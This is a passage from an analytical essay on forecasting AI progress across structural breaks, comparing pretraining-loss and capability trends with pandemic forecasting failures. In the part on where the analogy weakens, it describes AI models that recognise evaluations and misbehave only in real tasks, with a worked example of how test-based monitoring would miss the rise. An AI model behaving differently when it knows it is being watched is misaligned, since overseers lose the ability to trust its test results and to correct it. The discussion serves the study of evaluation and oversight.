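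A threshold set at a level of loss holds up better through a structural break than one set at a date. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits defined by loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal, in which each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The promise would still apply if progress sped up and laboratories approached the limit sooner. But they would have less time to reach the milestone, so any budget or research schedule based on the old trend would still be wrong.

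It is unclear whether the new rate will last. The steep line covers less than a year, and a temporary catch-up could produce the same shape as a lasting acceleration. In a pseudonymous post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, much as Airbnb's gradual transition levels off. Extending the steep line would then repeat the mistake made with the ramp fitted to three months of Australian visitor numbers.

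The old rate is uncertain too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so an uncorrected series would understate progress before the break and make the factor of seven too high. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI used little held-out text, though he doubts that the acceleration is a measurement artefact.

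A planner can act without knowing which explanation is right. If introducing a safeguard too late is ten times as bad as introducing it too early, the planner should prepare for the fast trend whenever its probability is above 1 in 11. Planning for the average of the two rates would be a poor compromise, because neither explanation predicts it.

The break also appears at different times in different measures. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on its index of model capabilities almost doubled in April 2024, when pretraining loss was still falling slowly. The two measures differ because laboratories also improve models after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but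 capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster who watched only loss would have missed the 2024 break, while one who watched only capability indices might have missed the 2026 break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two such indices show no change matching the 2026 break. METR tentatively explains this by differences in how well models use longer outputs.

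One of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no acceleration in 2024, possibly because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that the 2024 break was specific to OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's had a similar one in late 2025. If so, a trend fitted to whichever company was ahead mixes two series that changed at different times. Airbnb's model had a similar problem when it pooled markets that were recovering at different rates.

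### Where the analogy weakens

An AI system's conditions can change without anyone outside one company knowing. The trend in OpenAI's loss broke in February 2026, for example, and outsiders saw the figures nine months later. COVID-19 was public and its start was roughly dated, so hospitals knew in March 2020 that they should distrust their models, and Michigan paused its sepsis alert within weeks. The end of the pandemic, which had no agreed date, is a closer parallel to secret AI changes than its start. Many other AI changes are easier to date than anything in the pandemic, because providers announce new models. An operator can schedule a check for each announcement and run a fixed set of questions every day to catch unannounced changes.

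A second difference is that some AI models can detect that they are being evaluated, which, as Rao and colleagues note, raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests. A forecast of emergency visits doesn't change when someone checks it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of tests. If its successor misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 95% of tests, they will see it in only 0.5%. A CUSUM or tracking signal on these test results would miss this increase in real misbehaviour, and no evidence from the pandemic shows how to correct for this.

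People also react to measurement. Workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This could happen with a limit on pretraining loss. Lorica describes Anthropic's concern that laboratories would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without changing its loss. The limit would then weaken the relationship between loss and capability on which it depends. Pandemic data offer only a partial parallel. Reported cases lost their value as people switched to home tests, but people switched for convenience, not to avoid being counted.

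Many AI systems have no stable baseline. Airbnb could judge the difference between 2018 and 2020 against the difference between 2018 and 2019, two ordinary years. A company that changes its language model every few months, while its staff keep finding new uses for it, may never have an ordinary period to compare against. Without one, it cannot use methods that depend on a long history, including most drift indices and any alarm limit based on past errors.

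Two methods need less history. An operator can run the old and new models on the same recent cases, which shows whether the change helped even if both the cases and the models are new. The operator can also set the alarm limit by what the task requires. A firm that can tolerate sending 2% of refunds to the wrong customer can set the limit at 2%, whatever its error rate was last year. Neither method works well for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody has listed in advance the tasks users will bring it or decided how many errors are acceptable in each.
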